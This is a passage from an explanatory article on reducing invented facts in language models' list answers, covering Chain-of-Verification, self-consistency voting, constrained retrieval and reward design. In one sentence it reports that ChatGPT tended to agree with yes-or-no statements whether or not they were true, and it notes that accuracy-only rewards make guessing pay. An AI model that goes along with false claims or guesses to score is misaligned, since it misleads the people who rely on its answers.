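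|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.55 | 4.05 |
| Check with the draft in view | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 1.69 |
| Draft hidden, questions answered together | 0.38 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Draft hidden, each question answered alone | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 1.52 |

(The dashes stand for a result whose published item counts contradict its published precision.)

Over 100 Wikidata queries, the best version of the checking method would turn 59 right names and 295 wrong ones into 38 right and 68 wrong. That is a loss of more than a third of the right names, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. Almost two thirds of the remaining names would still be wrong, and at least 62 of the 100 queries would end up with no right name. On the category questions, checking removed over 60% of the wrong items and hardly any right ones.

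The check also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the filtering step did in the book lists. Assuming the final names all came from the draft, a right name on the Wikidata questions was about 2.8 times as likely to be kept as a wrong one, compared with about 1.5 times for GPT-4's books. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison is rough.

Hiding the draft helps because a draft that calls Clinton a New Yorker makes the model more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. On the Wikidata questions, 0.98 wrong names per query remained when the model could see the draft, compared with 0.68 when it saw only the questions.

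Open questions, such as "Where was Clinton born?", are also better checks than yes-or-no questions, such as "Was Clinton born in New York?" On the category lists, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions when the model answered each one alone. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the statement in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

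These list tests count all wrong items, including real politicians born in another city, so they don't measure how well the method removes people or films that don't exist.

Its effect on false statements is clearer in biographies. In the most elaborate version, Llama 65B also compared each answer with the draft in a separate step. The share of statements that an automated checker found support for rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of statements per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. These figures imply that unsupported statements fell by about half, from roughly 7.3 to 3.5, while supported ones fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8.

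Checking doesn't always reduce the number of correct items. On 418 closed-book questions that each had several short answers, precision rose from 40% to 50% and completeness from 38% to 46%.

Simply asking for more reasoning did not have this effect. When Dhuliawala and colleagues told another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to think step by step, the number of wrong names per Wikidata query rose from 3.93 to 8.92, while right ones rose only from 0.55 to 0.75. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because the software that picked the names out of each response may have included some that the model mentioned only while reasoning.

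### What a model misses in its own work

Self-checking assumes that a model can recognise facts it fails to produce. No published study appears to have repeated the list tests on models from 2025 or 2026, but *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested this assumption on recent models from OpenAI and Google. They asked the models for facts such as the final scores of basketball games, and separately asked whether a given score was right.

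For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Suppose a model with these rates checks 100 of its own answers, half of them right. It keeps 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 87% of the remaining answers are correct, but it also discards a fifth of the right answers.

That estimate is probably too favourable, because the false scores in the test weren't the model's own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical image questions in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when it was another model's. If the same ratios applied to the basketball scores, the model would accept 24% to 54% of its wrong answers instead of 12%, or 12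 to 27 of the 50. Hiding the draft stops the model from copying an error, but the same weights that produced the error are used to check it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers for this reason, particularly in specialised fields.

How well a model can catch its own errors depends on how often the fact appeared in its training data. Davidson and colleagues found that models could neither produce nor judge facts that appeared too rarely, could judge but not reliably produce facts that appeared more often, and could do both for facts that appeared very often. Self-checking should help most with the middle group. An obscure author's titles may appear too rarely for a model to judge them.

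Models are also worse at rejecting false statements that are nearly true. When Davidson and colleagues asked about weekly music charts, models were more likely to accept a false position for a song if it had held that position in a neighbouring week. By analogy, a model may be more likely to accept a real Morrison novel with a slightly wrong date than a novel by someone else. More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve checking overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

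The method does little to catch omissions, because its questions come from the draft. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in word lists and had models review them. The models flagged lists with an extra word about 30 percentage points more often than correct lists. For lists with a missing word, the difference was only 9 points and could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also had models sample candidates and then verify them. The models' F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, was between 0.13 and 0.21, no better than when they listed everything at once.

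### Keeping what several lists agree on

Another approach is to make the same request several times in separate conversations and keep only the items that recur. If the request is for a list of titles, one the model remembers well should appear in most of the lists, while an invented one may be different each time. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) applies this to prose by grouping similar statements from several responses and dropping the small groups.

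Suppose that each of n lists includes a given item with probability p, independently of the others, and that the rule keeps items found in at least t lists. The chance that the item survives is

P(keep) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = t to n.

Ivor Tamsin is a hypothetical novelist with 12 books. A model includes four of the books in 90% of its lists, another four in 40%, and the remaining four in none. It also includes one invented title in 80% of its lists and 60 others in 5% each. The table shows the average result of different rules.

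| Rule | Real titles | Invented titles | Invented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a single list | 5.2 | 3.8 | 42% |
| Keep titles in any of five lists | 7.7 | 14.6 | 65% |
| Keep titles in at least three of five | 5.2 | 1.0 | 16% |
| Keep titles in at least four of five | 4.0 | 0.7 | 16% |

Requiring three appearances removes almost all of the rare inventions and, on average, loses no real titles compared with a single list. But the most frequent invention still survives 94% of the time. Requiring four appearances loses more than one real title and leaves the invented share unchanged, because this invention recurs more reliably than half of the real titles the model can produce. Merging all the lists gives the most complete answer but also by far the most inventions.

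Real lists aren't fully independent, since they come from the same weights. *SAC3* (2023) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement doesn't prove that an answer is true. A model's first answer can also be right even when its later samples don't support it. At temperature 0, the lists would be nearly identical, so a vote would add almost no information.

Comparing answers from different models can expose an invention that one model gives repeatedly. When OpenAI's researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. But models can share errors. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each over 90% accurate on stock prices, yet failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

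In the study by Zhao and colleagues, voting on single-answer questions reduced wrong answers mainly by turning them into abstentions. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a stricter rule for such questions. The model answers once at temperature 0 and several more times at temperature 1, and the system returns the first answer only if at least half of the others agree with it. When the answer is a list, a vote can drop one title and keep the rest, but the single-answer results don't show how many real titles voting would remove.

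### Limiting the model to passages that exist

Software can also prevent a model from inventing passages by restricting its output to those in a fixed collection, as Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did in *Self-Retrieval*. Despite its name, their system does much more than prompt a model to write from memory.

The model first learns to produce a whole passage from the collection when given one sentence from it. It then trains on questions paired with suitable passages. Given a question, the model writes the title of a document and then a passage from that document. A prefix tree, a branching record of every text in the collection, determines which tokens the model may write next.

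For a small collection of Toni Morrison's titles, the tree might allow "The", "Sula", "Song" and "Tar" as opening words. After "The", the model could only write "Bluest". Even if it assigned a high probability to "Orchard", the software would remove that option, so the model could never produce *The Orchard at Lorain*. Once the model has written enough to identify a single passage, the system fills in the rest from the collection.

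The model also judges each passage. Tang and colleagues rank the results by

S = S_T · S_P,

where S_T is higher for titles that the model finds more probable, and S_P is higher when the model is less likely to reject the passage with a response such as "cannot answer the query".

The tests used about 40,000 Wikipedia documents per question set, split into around a million passages. The system ranked the right passage first for 62–63% of the Natural Questions items and 59–60% of the TriviaQA items, depending on model size. The best conventional search systems in the comparison scored slightly lower. Without the model's own judgement of the passages, the smaller model's score fell from 62% to 55% on Natural Questions and from 59% to 47% on TriviaQA.

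The system's design prevents it from inventing passages, but its first choice was still wrong in about four out of ten cases. Some of those passages may have contained the answer anyway, since the score counts only the passages that the question set lists as correct. The tree always leads to some passage, even if nothing in the collection fits the question, and it constrains only titles and passages, so an answer that the model writes afterwards can still be false. With the smaller model, 46% of such answers on Natural Questions exactly matched the reference, compared with 41% for a conventional search system paired with a similar model. Tang and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining answers were invented.

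This is a form of external retrieval because the tree is a copy of the collection outside the weights, and it rules out text that the weights alone would produce. The model does the searching but still relies on the collection, so the guarantee depends on what the collection contains. If a catalogue covers all novelists, the model can still attribute *Humboldt's Gift* to Morrison, and if *Sula* is missing from it, the model can't name the book however well it has learned the title.

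The method also has practical limits. Tang and colleagues tested it on at most 200,000 documents, found that it retrieved more slowly than ordinary search, and left the problem of adding new documents to future work.

### Training models to recall and to decline

Training can change what a model retrieves from memory without giving it documents to search. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall a larger share of them, which is a reason to train for recall directly.

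Ma and Hewitt did this with GPT-OSS-20B. They suspected that reasoning models don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts, because they learned to reason mostly on mathematics and code. In support of this, adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised scores on two sets of factual questions by an average of 0.8 points across four models. Even GPT-5.2 gained about a point on each set.

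They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. An exact match with the reference answer received a reward of 1, a longer answer that contained the reference received 0.5, and anything else received 0. Answers in the wrong format received a small penalty.

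The gains were about 10 points on TriviaQA and 4 on Natural Questions, compared with 3.7 points and less than one from simply training the model on its own successful reasoning. The gains carried over only partly to other questions. On HotpotQA, the score rose from 25.5% to 27.6%. On SimpleQA, which has more obscure questions, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ma and Hewitt measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the model fabricated less. Their reward gave it no reason to. "I don't know" earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing paid, as it does on scoreboards based on accuracy. To encourage abstention, a reward has to make wrong answers costly. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c, then guessing pays on average only when the probability p of being right satisfies

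p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, the threshold is 50%. With c = 3, it is 75%. The threshold works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right reasonably well.

Other proposals target false statements more directly. *Do I Really Know?* trains models to verify their own facts. Gekhman and colleagues improved results by selecting reasoning traces with correct facts. They suggest rewarding parts of the reasoning as well as the final answer, which might achieve the same gain through training.

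Some current models abstain when their memory is poor. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, to produce sparsely covered facts, it declined most of the questions. They think this is probably a deliberate result of training, and a sensible one, since the model's accuracy on those questions was close to zero. But it wasn't as cautious when they gave it a possible answer to check. A developer who adds a self-checking step to such a model could lose some of the benefit of its abstaining.

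Training on single answers also leaves out a decision that every list requires. Chen and colleagues express the probability of a list with items e₁ to e_k as

p(list) = p(stop | e₁, …, e_k) · Π p(e_i | e₁, …, e_{i−1}).

The probability that a model writes a given list is the product of its probabilities of choosing each item in turn, multiplied by its probability of stopping after the last one. Rewarding single answers can improve recall of individual titles, but it doesn't directly teach the model to end a list when it runs out of them.

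Training on lists would require complete answer keys, and models are poor at writing those. When Chen and colleagues used model-written keys as the training reward, accuracy on a task with simple rules was 1.9 points lower than with exact keys. On a synonym task, it was 18.5 points lower, although that task's reference list was incomplete.

### What a user can do with a list request

Someone who wants all of Morrison's books from the 1970s should start with a catalogue, if there is one, because this approach has the best experimental support. In the book-list experiments, supplying a list almost eliminated irrelevant titles and made the answers far more complete. No method that relies on memory has shown a comparable gain on lists.

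For some requests, such as novels set in lighthouses, there may be no complete list. The user can then have the model suggest candidates and look up each one. The lookup should confirm the author and date as well as the title, since a real book such as *Humboldt's Gift* can appear with the wrong author or date.

A failed lookup doesn't prove that a work is invented. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation-checking software, found that AI agents with search tools flagged an entry as soon as one database lacked it. How often such flags are correct depends on how common inventions are. Suppose a checker flags 90% of invented titles and 10% of real ones. Its flags are correct 86% of the time if 40% of the titles are invented, but only 16% of the time if 2% are. It therefore makes sense to check a second catalogue before deleting a title, especially when the list is mostly reliable.

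Exact conditions, such as a title's first letter or year of publication, are better checked with code. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked for the words that met it. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters scored an F1 of 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed the words without reasoning first. The three smaller models scored at least 0.98 when they instead wrote the rule as a short Python function, which a computer then applied.

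Stronger models need this less if they can reason first. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 when it listed the words without reasoning and 0.98 with reasoning. Still, a user can inspect code and run it on thousands of titles. Code also can't miscopy a title, whereas 42% of what the smallest Qwen model listed wasn't among the words it had just seen.

These tests used complete lists and exact rules. Code can't supply a title missing from the list, and it will keep an invented one that meets the condition. It also can't find titles that contain a city's name unless it has a list of cities. Combining code with looked-up titles and dates should avoid most of these problems, and withholding the condition until the model has finished its list may also help, but both suggestions are inferences from separate experiments.

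The prompt should also allow a short or empty list. Otherwise, a model that runs out of titles it knows may make up others. *FActScore* (2023) found higher error rates in statements near the end of a generated text and in statements about rarer subjects. *HALoGEN* (2025) includes list requests with conditions that nothing can meet, so any item a model gives is wrong.

Permission to stop early may reduce invention in lists, but this is again an inference, mostly from single-answer questions, where models behaved very differently depending on whether the prompt invited them to write "I don't know". It will probably also make lists less complete. One answer in *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, gets every item right but leaves out two of the four correct items. A user who can look things up could ask the model to list doubtful titles separately, and then check them.
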